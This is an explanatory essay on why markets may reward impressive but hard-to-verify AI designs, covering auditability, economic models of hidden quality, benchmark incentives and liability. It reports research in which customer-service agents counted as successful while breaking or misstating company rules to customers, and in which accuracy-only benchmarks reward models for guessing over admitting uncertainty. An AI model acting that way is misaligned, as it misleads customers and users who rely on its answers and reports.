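# Market pressure toward impressive AI designs that are hard to verify

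## What makes an AI design easy or hard to check

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products can often reach the same goal with very different software. Some build from parts that a person can inspect, such as written rules, passages copied from a document or small statistical models. Others build around a generative model, which composes new text, code or other output. This is usually a large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text. An LLM writes fluently on almost any subject, but no one can yet reliably tell from its billions of numerical parameters why it gave a particular answer. One concern is that funding, marketing and competition push firms toward generative designs even for tasks where an inspectable design is more reliable. Testing that concern takes care, because a design can be easy to inspect and still give wrong answers.

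### One refund question, four designs

Researchers test customer-service agents with requests such as cancelling an airline ticket for a refund. One public test, τ²-bench, includes a fictional airline with a written policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a checker for such agents, condenses the policy's cancellation clause into one line: the passenger may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the ticket is in business class, or if travel insurance covers the reason.

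A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote, so a checker can trace each output to a rule. Here the rule is that one line, written as code. A checker can read all of it, compare it with the policy and test all sixteen combinations of its four yes-or-no conditions. The system is also deterministic, so the same booking always gets the same answer.

A program that follows written rules fails when a rule is wrong or when nobody foresaw the case. When an LLM turned the airline's policy into a checklist for *PolicyGuard*, it wrote one free-baggage allowance as three bags instead of four, and a line-by-line comparison caught the error. *PolicyBank* (2026) identifies a subtler fault in the policy itself. The text offers compensation for a delay only to passengers who also want to change or cancel. This is not the intended behaviour, but a program that follows the clause exactly will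 deny compensation to every delayed passenger who keeps the booking. And if the airline moves a flight by nine hours without cancelling it, the cancellation rule returns "no", whether or not its writers would have wanted that.

An extractive system answers by showing passages copied from a source. It might return the clause "All reservations can be cancelled within 24 hours of booking" from the policy text that *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces. A checker can open the policy and confirm that the words are there, but an accurate quotation can still mislead if the system omits other relevant passages. A passenger who booked three days ago and bought insurance may read that clause and conclude that no refund is due, because the sentence on insurance is elsewhere in the policy. The passage may also come from an old version of the policy.

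Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first finds documents and then has an LLM write an answer from them. A passenger who asks about cancelling might get the direct reply "Yes, your insurance lets you cancel for any reason", with a link. A checker can inspect the retrieved documents and the reply, but not the writing step between them. In this example, nothing in the policy supports "for any reason", so the reply is an ungrounded answer, meaning that its cited sources do not fully support it, whether or not it is true.

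Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how common such gaps were in that year's systems. Human raters checked cited answers to 480 questions sentence by sentence. When GPT-4 wrote the answer and a separate tool then looked for citations, the citations fully supported 43.4% of sentences. For Google's Gemini, with its feature for double-checking a response, the share was 15.0%. Experimental versions that selected quotations and then wrote from them did far better, so the order of the steps matters a lot. The products have changed since 2024, so the percentages are probably out of date.

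The last design is an LLM that answers from memory, without a document. Its reply draws on its training text, perhaps on another airline's policy or last year's. The typical failure is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a generative model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to training and testing methods that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists translation and summarising systems from before LLMs that had the same fault.

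With this design, a checker can only sample outputs. If 300 randomly chosen replies contain no errors, the checker can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free replies, and someone who knows the policy has to read each one. The result applies only to questions like those in the sample, and it stops applying when the developer changes the model.

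### Following the process and checking the output

A system is auditable if an outsider can check it with reasonable effort. The outsider might follow the process from the input through each step to the answer, or check the output, which requires only a practical way to find out whether the answer is right.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to illustrate the difference between understanding how a program reached an answer and being able to check that answer. A program highlights a route to the exit. A person may have no idea how the program found the route, yet can confirm it in seconds by tracing it. Conversely, a lender's scoring formula may be an interpretable model, short enough for anyone to redo the arithmetic, but on the day of the loan nobody can tell whether its forecast of repayment is correct.

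Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide whether to accept a program's advice only if it helps them check the output. They tabulate 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments in which people received a model's recommendation with an explanation. In five tasks, the explanation let the person verify the answer, and in all five the person and the model together outperformed either alone. The pair outperformed either alone in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, with their theory already in mind.

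| Design | Following the process | Checking one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Possible from start to finish | Apply the rule by hand |
| Quoted passage | Partial: the ranking that chose the passage may be opaque | Open the source and read around the quotation |
| RAG | Partial: the documents are visible, the writing step is not | Compare each sentence with the documents |
| LLM from memory | Not possible | Find the policy independently |

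The verification cost, meaning the time, money and expertise needed to find out whether an output is right, rises as you move down the table. Worledge and colleagues found that just paraphrasing a quotation added over 40% to the time a rater took to check a sentence, and that the freest answers took up to three times as long to check as quotations.

Checking outputs also requires deciding which outputs count. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reviewed the conversations of three LLM agents that handled airline and shop customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The benchmark counts a success when the booking database ends in the right state. Depending on the model and the setting, 27–78% of those successes involved a violation, such as breaking a company rule or misstating one to the customer. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5, the model behind one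 of the three agents, also did most of the judging. The airline task of *AppSci-Bench* (2026) still scores only the outcome. A judge records whether the agent complied with policy, but that record has zero weight in the score.

Even an easy check catches no errors if nobody makes it, as a refund dispute with Air Canada shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, consulted the chatbot on the airline's website. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot's reply said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply also linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel, so one click would have exposed the error. Moffatt relied on the reply. The tribunal found this reasonable because it saw no reason why customers should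 have to check one part of a website against another, and it ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

### Why simple does not mean reliable

Air Canada's chatbot may not have hallucinated. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of system it was, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, pointed out that the chatbot may have been rule-based, with an inaccurate or outdated script. A fixed script can give every customer the same wrong answer for years.

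A summary can mislead even when every word is copied from the source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 such summaries, produced by 16 extractive systems from 100 English news articles. Two annotators checked each summary for five problems and then compared their judgments. They found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%. The most common was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to (15.4%), followed by a sentence whose "but" or "also" had lost its context (10.7%). In 3.9% of summaries a word referred to the wrong thing, and in 1.1% two fragments together implied a false connection. For example, one summary of an article about Mount Everest put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", when the climbers had died trying to reach the peak. Another 4.9% misled in some other way, such as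 through biased selection, counting only the cases on which both annotators agreed.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 30% and 42% of generated summaries of articles from the same collection were unfaithful. The 30% figure for generated text counts only summaries whose content does not follow from the article. By that standard, the extractive systems failed in about 5% of cases (the wrong references and the false connections), so quotation was much safer in this test, though still not safe. The systems compared are older than today's LLMs, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would score.

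Rule-based programs have a different weakness, which McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called being "brittle": they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually give no warning when used outside it. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections using rules that each had a pattern to match and an action to take. Used as intended, it outscored practising physicians and matched specialists. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, and the patient would probably have died of cholera long before the course ended. Testing against known cases does not remove the difficulty. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, had an LLM and a search procedure write short programs for visual puzzles, each defined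 by a few worked examples. They obtained programs that reproduced every example for 106 of 120 puzzles, but on at least 38 of those 106, their method still failed on the new input.

Rules also need upkeep. XCON, a rule-based program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and its maintainers changed about half of them every year. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) consider this maintenance, rather than accuracy, the main problem with rules. Their results show that rules also tend to miss cases. On a set of bank customers' queries, 126 rules were right 97.6% of the time when they applied, close to an LLM's 98%, but they applied to only 62.5% of the queries.

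### Three explanations for a move to generative designs

When a firm replaces rules or quotations with a generative model, the simplest explanation is that the new design is more useful or more general. The bank queries are good evidence that it can be, and so is the puzzle experiment by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues. The same LLM solved 93 of 120 puzzles when it could answer directly, but at most 68 when it had to write a program that a checker could run. Rules work better for some other tasks. In *Plant Memory* (2026), rules identified the type of failure in factory maintenance records with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for an LLM, although the records were synthetic and the LLM might outperform the rules on less familiar wording.

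In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) found that which of two designs works better can depend on the length of the job. One was an LLM that applied written rules by itself. The other was a hybrid in which the LLM read the text and a rule engine made the decisions. The two were about equally accurate in conversations of up to 48 questions. At 64 questions the LLM alone got 39 of 60 conversations right, and at 96 it got 31, while the hybrid made no mistakes in 770 runs. The tests used synthetic conversations, and the researchers develop the rule engine they tested. Still, a general claim that either design is more reliable means little unless the task is specified.

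If a firm chose the generative design because it is useful, the design should outperform the alternatives in a test on the firm's own task that counts errors as well as coverage. The firm should also choose it for internal work that investors don't see, and customers should stay after they encounter its mistakes.

Cost may also explain why firms switch from rules to LLMs. Writing the airline's rules takes people who know the policy, whereas a firm can put an LLM in front of customers in an afternoon. On an easy document review, Handschuh and colleagues paid 0.28 cents a run for the LLM alone and 0.72 cents for the hybrid. If cost is the reason, firms with many fast-changing rules should switch first, and the switching should slow as rules get cheaper to write. Rules are already getting cheaper. Kovács and colleagues had an LLM draft a working rule set for finding personal details in court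 decisions in about twelve minutes. Comparing engineering budgets before and after the switch would test this explanation, provided they include the cost of verification. A firm that stops paying rule-writers and leaves its customers to check the answers has shifted the cost to them and may not have reduced the total.

The remaining explanation is that generative products impress investors and buyers who cannot check reliability. A firm can give a fluent demonstration in a minute, but it needs thousands of checked answers to report an honest error rate. Building the model may then work as a signal, a visible and expensive action from which outsiders infer a quality they cannot see. This applies especially to credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. If this motive drives a firm, its publicity should emphasize the model and leave out measured errors, the launch should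 follow its fundraising schedule more closely than any test result, and expert buyers should be harder to win than inexperienced ones. The firm should also retreat once outsiders publish error rates.

These explanations can all be true of one firm, and some evidence fits more than one. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, raters scored freely written answers as much as 200% higher for usefulness than bare quotations, but they were judging how useful an answer seemed, often without knowing enough to tell whether it was correct. That supports the first and third explanations equally well. A retreat after bad publicity is also ambiguous, since a firm that honestly overrated its product would retreat too. The best evidence would be pre-launch documents that record what the firm knew about its error rate, but these seldom become public.

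Four questions follow for any particular case:

1. Was a checkable design available, and was it more reliable at the same task?
2. What did the firm tell investors and customers?
3. What suggests that market pressure drove the choice, and not usefulness or cost?
4. What happened afterwards?

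## Why a market can reward a less reliable design

A seller can lose money by offering better quality if buyers do not see it. The suspicion that firms choose generative designs to impress people who cannot check them rests on this more general claim. Economists have developed several versions of the claim since 1970, mostly about cars, doctors and job applicants. The versions differ in what buyers fail to see, and therefore in which remedy would work.

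### Quality that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof gave the simplest version of the argument in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where a lemon is a bad used car. Owners know how good their cars are but buyers don't, so all cars sell at one price. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Ideally, every car would be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. If the price falls to 0.6, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only 0.45 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

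Real markets seldom collapse like this, partly because buyers learn from using what they buy. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) describes purchases where buyers learn little from use. A patient whose surgeon removes a healthy appendix recovers just like a patient who needed the operation. Such purchases are the credence goods discussed in the previous section, and many AI answers are credence goods too. A traveller who gets a wrong answer about refunds finds out when the airline rejects the claim, but someone who reads a subtly wrong summary may never find out.

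Reputation, the usual reply to Akerlof, drives customers away from a firm that sells bad answers only if they notice the errors and trace them to the product. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) cites an experiment in which people treated algorithmic advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly. The paper adds that in many organisations the buyer of an AI system, its user and the person it harms are all different people, so the complaint may never reach whoever renews the contract. Reputation should therefore work best for products whose errors surface quickly and harm the buyer.

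### Two firms and a choice of quality

An AI firm chooses how reliable to make its product, unlike the owner of a used car, which is already good or bad when it goes on sale. Zhang and colleagues model that choice with two competing firms, each of which builds either a reliable or an unreliable version of a service and then sets a price. The reliable version costs *c* more per user to run, and each user loses *ℓ* in convenience because its answers are slower. It also saves each user errors worth *v*, but only a fraction λ of users recognise this before they buy. The rest compare only price and speed. The model also includes *t*, the strength with which habit and existing software tie users to one firm, and *F*, the one-off cost of developing the reliable version.

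If only one firm is reliable, the average user sees an advantage of λ*v* − *ℓ* in its product. The firm can turn that advantage into a higher price and a larger market share. Its profit is the margin on each sale multiplied by the share, and both contain the same term, so the term appears squared:

(3*t* + λ*v* − *ℓ* − *c*)² ÷ 18*t* − *F*

Two unreliable firms earn *t*/2 each. If we ignore the development cost for now and use the illustrative values *t* = 1, *v* = 1.5, *c* = 0.3 and *ℓ* = 0.2, which are not estimates of any real market, each firm earns 0.5. The table shows what happens when one of them becomes reliable.

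| Users who recognise reliability (λ) | Reliable firm's price | Its market share | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.23 | 47% | 0.436 | 0.569 |
| 33% | 1.30 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 57% | 0.642 | 0.376 |
| 100% | 1.63 | 67% | 0.889 | 0.222 |

A firm profits from making its product more reliable only if λ exceeds (*c* + *ℓ*)/*v*, which here is one third. Below that level, a firm that improves its product loses money and its unreliable rival gains. If both firms were reliable, they would not stay that way, because at λ = 20% either could raise its profit from 0.5 to 0.569 by switching to the worse version.

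Yet each user who gets the reliable version avoids errors worth 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 for the delay and 0.3 for the running cost leaves a gain to society of 1.0. Users get the benefit of fewer errors whether or not they expected it. At λ = 20%, one reliable firm would add about 0.47 to total welfare before development costs, but the firm itself would lose 0.064. Zhang and colleagues call this region a "quality trap".

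Full understanding (λ at 100%) narrows the gap but does not close it. A firm with an unreliable rival would then pay up to 0.389 to develop the reliable version, but society would gain from one reliable firm at any development cost up to about 0.64. The firm cannot collect the whole benefit because its rival responds by cutting prices.

The model explains why firms provide too little reliability better than it explains why they choose opaque designs. It assumes that reliability costs more and slows the product down, which is reasonable for an LLM that checks its own drafts several times. But showing a quotation or running a written rule can be faster and cheaper than generating an answer. If *c* and *ℓ* were both zero, even the smallest group of attentive users would make reliability profitable, so a firm would need some other reason to reject the checkable design.

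A market might reward a less reliable design because fluent writing appeals to buyers. Suppose a checkable product costs no more to run and its reliability is worth 1.5 per user, but it looks less impressive, which lowers its value to buyers by 0.6. The firm then profits from choosing the checkable design only if at least 40% of users recognise its reliability. If users keep enjoying the fluent product, giving it up also costs society the 0.6, but if the appeal fades after the demonstration, society loses the full 1.5 per user when the firm picks the fluent design.

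Improving accuracy may not be profitable even when customers can see error rates. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) models two firms with public rates of false positives and false negatives, selling to customers who mind one kind of error more than the other. For a chatbot, a hallucination resembles a false positive and an unnecessary "I don't know" resembles a false negative. Suppose firm A has 30% false positives and 5% false negatives, and firm B has 20% and 10%. If A cuts its false positives to 26% at no cost, Kumar's pricing formulas imply that A's revenue drops by about 13%, because the two products become more alike, which leads B to lower its price and forces A to do the same.

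A firm whose selling point is that it always has an answer could therefore lose money by hallucinating less. This result depends on customers disagreeing about which error is worse. In the same model, when all customers weigh the two kinds of error equally, the firm with fewer total errors can charge twice as much as its rival.

### Certificates and disclosure

If too few users recognise reliability, a firm could pay for an outside audit or a standard test report to convince more of them. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, raising the share of users who recognise reliability by *x* costs *kx*²/2 when each unit of certification raises that share by one unit, so each additional user costs more to convince than the last.

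Suppose λ again starts at 20%. If *k* is 1, the reliable firm spends about 0.19, raises λ to 82% and earns 0.581, more than the 0.5 it would earn by staying unreliable. If *k* is 2, it does best by spending 0.07 and raising λ only to 47%. It then earns 0.498, slightly less than it would earn by staying unreliable. So the price of an understandable certificate can determine which design a firm builds, even when every certificate is honest. A shared test that makes products easy to compare would lower that price for everyone, but a long technical report that few buyers can interpret would do little.

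In a more optimistic theory, firms publish their error rates without being pushed, through a process economists call unravelling. The theory assumes that disclosure is free, that buyers can verify it, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. The best firm publishes first. Buyers then know that the silent firms are worse on average, so the best of those publishes too, and the process continues until only the worst firm has a reason to stay silent.

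In practice, disclosure is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sellers reveal favourable facts selectively and obscure the rest with complexity. For instance, makers of healthier foods tend to provide nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often do not, and mandatory labels change what people buy. An AI developer can similarly choose to publish the benchmarks on which its model did well.

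Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on how buyers cope. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

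In three groups, participants saw only the systems' names. In three others, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A smaller group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons and one good system, saw both the accuracy score and a training-data quality score. Together, these were enough to identify the good system.

| Lemons among ten systems | Good systems among those with a high accuracy score | Gain from the score, per ten decisions |
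|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1.2 more correct |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.8 more correct |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.3 more correct (not statistically significant) |

The accuracy score helped people pick better AI systems, as long as good systems were common enough for a high score to be informative, but it did not change how often people used the systems. Without a score, people learned little about how many systems were bad, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They used AI too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad.

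Full disclosure produced about three more correct answers per ten decisions than no disclosure, the largest gain in the study. But although participants with full disclosure could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them almost a fifth of what they could have earned. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and leftover distrust as reasons. Participants often turned down a good product that they could recognise, which counts against the view that buyers simply fall for AI.

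The experiment tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument, because the researchers fixed the prices and simulated the sellers. They also replaced the pool of systems after each decision, so no system could earn a reputation. A lemon that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question does worse than a coin toss. Real unreliable products fail less obviously, and their users rarely get instant feedback, so people probably learn even more slowly outside the laboratory.

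### Effort goes where the score is

Reliability can also suffer when everyone can measure part of what matters but not the rest. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured duties draws effort to them and away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward only what it can measure.

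LLM developers usually measure accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. It is harder to tell from that number whether the model knows when not to answer. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two models that have the same knowledge, one of which admits when it is unsure while the other always guesses. If both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly, the cautious model scores 60. The guesser averages 70 correct answers and 30 false ones, which do not lower its score. Under this scoring, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right.

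Two OpenAI models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined to answer 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Subtracting just a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking, giving o4-mini 20.25 and gpt-5-thinking-mini 20.7.

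If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses *L* points and declining to answer scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up drug dose does more damage than a made-up film date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gave little. They then tested whether such scoring discourages a known remedy for hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. They applied this remedy to four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

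The remedy reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models' penalised scores also rose. A developer that watches an accuracy ranking therefore has a reason to leave the remedy out, even though including it would improve a penalised score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

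Developers can directly train models to decline to answer when they don't know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving a model a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. It is still uncertain how much developers lose by training models this way.

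Accuracy scores may not influence firms' product decisions very much. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on this test, and then published the comparison. That is one firm and one benchmark, but it shows that a developer can accept a lower headline score. The arithmetic proves that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that they control what firms sell, which also depends on whether customers complain more about errors than about refusals.

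### Cheap answers and expensive checks

In the two-firm model, the share of users who recognise reliability stays fixed unless someone pays to raise it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the problem grows as AI improves. In its account, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and models absorb more knowledge. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on how fast people can read and test the work and how long its consequences take to appear. The set of tasks that AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the set that people can afford to check.

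Catalini and colleagues see the early spread of generative AI as a sign of this. The first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can often judge in seconds. Longer and riskier jobs are harder to judge, but firms still gain from automating them. At some point, deploying unverified work becomes profitable.

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract review for $1, and an expert can check it for $50. One draft in 25 contains an error that costs somebody $5,000, so the average unchecked draft does $200 of damage. If the check catches the errors, it is worth $50. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the damage, skipping the check costs it $20 on average and saves it $50. The firm skips the check and gains $30 on average, while its clients lose $180. Cheaper drafts do not change this comparison, but they increase the number of drafts that somebody must decide whether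 to check.

The supply of people who can check the work may shrink too. Junior staff learn to judge work by first doing routine tasks, so a firm that automates those tasks trains fewer future experts. Firms could use one AI system to check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with similar blind spots will miss the same errors and create false confidence.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that human time limits verification. That assumption describes medical opinions and business forecasts well, but it fits poorly where a short program can test the output completely, as with the airline's cancellation rule. AI also makes some checks easier, for instance by drafting rules that people can then inspect. How hard an output is to verify therefore depends partly on how the firm designs its product. For example, a firm makes its output harder to check when it chooses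 free-form answers where quotations would do.

### When an expensive model is a signal

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) examines how better sellers might reveal their quality through their behaviour when buyers lack information. In his example, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A year of schooling costs the less productive workers 1, in effort and money, and the more productive ones 0.5. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and a wage of 1 to everyone else. Getting the schooling leaves the more productive workers with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1, but would leave the others with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so only the more productive workers get it. Employers can then tell the groups apart, even if nobody learned anything from the schooling.

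A signal works only if it costs good sellers less than bad ones, by enough that bad sellers choose not to send it. If schooling cost both groups 0.5 a year, everybody would study, and employers could not use a diploma to tell the groups apart.

This condition is useful for testing some critics' claim that large AI projects spread partly because they confer prestige. These critics argue that engineers gain standing by solving problems their peers know are hard, even when a redesign would have made the problem easy or unnecessary, and that companies gain standing by spending on things outsiders know are expensive. Few people can judge software, but anyone can see that a data centre full of specialised chips was expensive. The critics compare this spending to the potlatch, a feast at which Indigenous hosts in the Pacific Northwest displayed their wealth by giving away or destroying valuable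 goods. They accept that the models are often very useful, and argue that this makes the prestige motive harder to notice.

By Spence's standard, such spending can signal engineering skill or financial backing. Training a large model from scratch costs a capable team less because it wastes fewer attempts, so a working model is decent evidence of skill. A big data centre costs a firm less if it can borrow cheaply, so building one is evidence of financial backing. Neither cost depends much on how often the firm's product gives customers a wrong answer. An investor who takes the spending as proof of skill or money may therefore be right, but it gives customers no such grounds for believing the product is reliable.

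For most firms that sell AI products, even the evidence of skill is thin, because they rent a model from one of a few large developers. Good and bad firms pay the same rate, and either can add a chat window within days. In Spence's terms, this is like schooling that is equally easy for every worker, so it doesn't distinguish the good firms from the bad. Investors might still reward firms for it out of fashion or inexperience, but that would be a mistake. Stock-market evidence is needed to tell whether they do.

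The prestige argument also explains expensive designs better than it explains hard-to-verify ones. A team that proves mathematically that its software has no errors of a certain kind has solved a hard problem at great expense, but it has no audience that can appreciate this in a one-minute demonstration. So the prestige argument explains why designs are hard to check only when combined with the earlier point about hidden quality.

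A high price doesn't reliably signal quality in this setting either. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) note that price can indicate quality, but generally only where the better product costs more per unit to produce. If a developer pays for accuracy once, during development, a careless competitor can charge the same high price at no extra cost.

A promise to pay for errors meets Spence's condition. Suppose a firm offers $1,000 for every harmful error. The promise costs a reliable firm $1 per answer if one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and it costs an unreliable firm $20 per answer if one in 50 is. If customers pay an extra $5 per answer for the promise, the reliable firm gains $4 per answer, while the unreliable one would lose $15 by copying it. In 2023 Microsoft made a similar promise, to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its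 AI software's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this promise could attract users and commit Microsoft to avoiding infringements. Such promises work less well for credence goods, because customers can claim only for the errors they discover.

### Who should pay for a hallucination

Courts and legislators can impose a similar promise on firms that would not make it voluntarily. In the two-firm example, where 20% of users can recognise reliability, a firm would find the reliable version worthwhile once it saved more than 0.2 per user in expected damages, ignoring development costs, and users would not have to understand anything new. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues prefer liability to disclosure where users cannot easily check reliability and the harm is large and traceable. They also warn that heavy liability could keep useful products off the market or make them refuse too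 many requests.

De Chiara and colleagues study an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who consults an AI system before deciding whether to take a risky course that might harm a client. The expert can pay to check the system's recommendation, but a check catches only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but outsiders don't see how much.

If the expert is liable, the expert has the right incentives to check, because the expert bears both the burden of checking and the harm from errors. But the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy beyond the publicly known baseline, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert may check too little because the developer will cover the damages.

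Developers' efforts to make a product accurate and users' efforts to check it can also weaken the incentive for each other. Suppose the risky course turns out badly 30% of the time and causes harm of 20. If expert users never check, each percentage point of extra accuracy saves a liable developer 0.03 in expected damages. If they catch 80% of hallucinations, the same point saves it only 0.006. Better checking by users can therefore leave them with a less accurate product.

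Reputational concerns can backfire in this model too. An expert who worries a lot about being blamed for a bad outcome will follow the AI system only if it is very accurate. If reaching that level would cost the developer more than it gains, the developer stops investing in accuracy altogether rather than making a smaller improvement.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the better liability rule may change as the technology improves. Holding the expert liable can be the better choice only while AI systems are accurate enough to be worth using but still need checking. Once they are accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, the developer should be liable. A compromise would hold the developer liable only if the expert had checked, but then some experts would check mainly to protect themselves. If outsiders could observe accuracy, the dilemma would disappear in this model because,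 with the expert liable, customers would pay for a better system and developers would build one. That is a reason to pair liability with certification.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* the tribunal made the airline pay, but the sum was small. An airline that expects few such claims would save little by having someone check its chatbot's replies. It should expect few, because a customer has to discover the error, connect it to the chatbot, keep a record of the conversation and think the refund worth a legal dispute.

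## What investors pay for when a company says AI

In the late 1990s, a company could raise its share price by adopting an internet-style name. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that did so between June 1998 and July 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected from the market's movements. Companies with little or no business online gained about as much as real internet firms. The gain had not faded by the end of the study, which was before internet shares crashed in 2000.

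Changing a company's name costs almost nothing and leaves the product as it was, so the gain comes close to measuring what the label alone was worth. AI announcements are harder to interpret, because a company that starts talking about AI may also be building something useful with it, and then investors are right to pay more. To isolate the label's effect, a researcher has to find companies that talk about AI but do little with it.

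### Talk and hiring at 721 companies

In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) looked for companies on the US stock market that exaggerate or invent their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. The sample covers 721 companies outside the technology sector from early 2016 to mid-2024, or 20,135 company-quarters. Each company had at least 100 employees and had mentioned AI in at least one earnings call, where managers present quarterly results to investors and analysts.

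To measure talk, Li used managers' prepared remarks. A program found the 100 terms closest in meaning to "AI" in each year's calls. Li then had ChatGPT read the passages containing those terms, and kept only the passages about AI work that the company was currently doing itself and that required staff with AI skills. The score is the frequency of AI terms in the remarks, with more weight on the terms closest to "AI". To measure action, Li searched job descriptions in employees' résumés for the same terms and calculated the share of positions that involved AI. In the median quarter, that share was 0.04%.

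Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, but mostly because large, well-funded companies did more of both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, more talk did not lead to more AI staff at any point in the next two years, although it did before 2019.

Li's filter makes this result less damning, because a company that describes a project already under way may have hired the team beforehand. Honest talk therefore need not predict more hiring. Li's 2026 conference poster, also titled *AI Washing*, deals with this problem by counting talk about future plans instead, and still finds no link to later hiring. Hiring seems to be a reasonable measure of action, since companies with more AI staff later filed more AI patents, while companies that talked more about AI filed slightly fewer.

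### What the stock market paid for talk

A one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk was associated with an initial share-price gain of 0.25 percentage points, relative to the market, over the three days around an earnings announcement. (The paper's text gives the figure as 0.25 basis points, a hundred times smaller, but its results table and the poster's "+0.2%" both point to percentage points.) For a company worth $10 billion, that gain is $25 million. Having more AI staff was not associated with a gain over the same three days.

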